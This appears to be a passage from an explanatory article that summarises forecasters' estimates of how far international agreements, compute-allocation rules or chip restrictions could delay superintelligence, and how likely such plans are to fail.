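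Kokotajlo answers that the open projects would have about 100 times as much compute. If a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, the open projects could do so in months, so they could always stay ahead. He sees this as an advantage of Plan A over Plan S, under which a secret project would eventually overtake a frontier that had stopped advancing. However, the open projects could not speed up much, because the secret one would probably be copying their work. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

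Kokotajlo worries less about cheating than about regulators approving a dangerous AI because they wrongly believe it is safe. He thinks this is the most likely way for Plan A to fail, probably in the first few years, and it could cause a catastrophe even if every country obeyed the agreement. He puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%.

### How much delay it would bring

In the story, Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years but AGI by only about five, because AI reaches the level of top experts in 2035 instead of by 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the authors think people can slow superintelligence down but cannot prevent it.

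Lifland's estimates also imply a shorter delay than the story does. He expects the most dangerous stretch of development to take about six years under Plan A and one year in a race, a difference of five years. The authors give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening, so the expected delay is about two to nine months. This calculation is rough because it multiplies a median by a probability and ignores the smaller delays from the other plans, but it shows how much the forecast depends on politics.

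A milder rule might be easier to adopt. Kokotajlo suggests requiring American companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, which would leave 20% for research and training instead of roughly half. He guesses, without having studied it closely, that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. If research speed doubles each time compute quadruples, as Gan assumes, the slowdown would be 37%, near the middle of that range. Kokotajlo expects Chinese progress to slow as well, because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones.

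The longest forecast comes from an employee of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, who also worked on *AI 2040*. In the LessWrong discussion, they proposed heavily restricting the supply of chips without trying to stop algorithmic progress directly, and estimated that this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That would require algorithms to improve much more slowly when chips are scarce, because at the recent rate of about 3× a year they would become more than 14 million times as efficient in 15 years.
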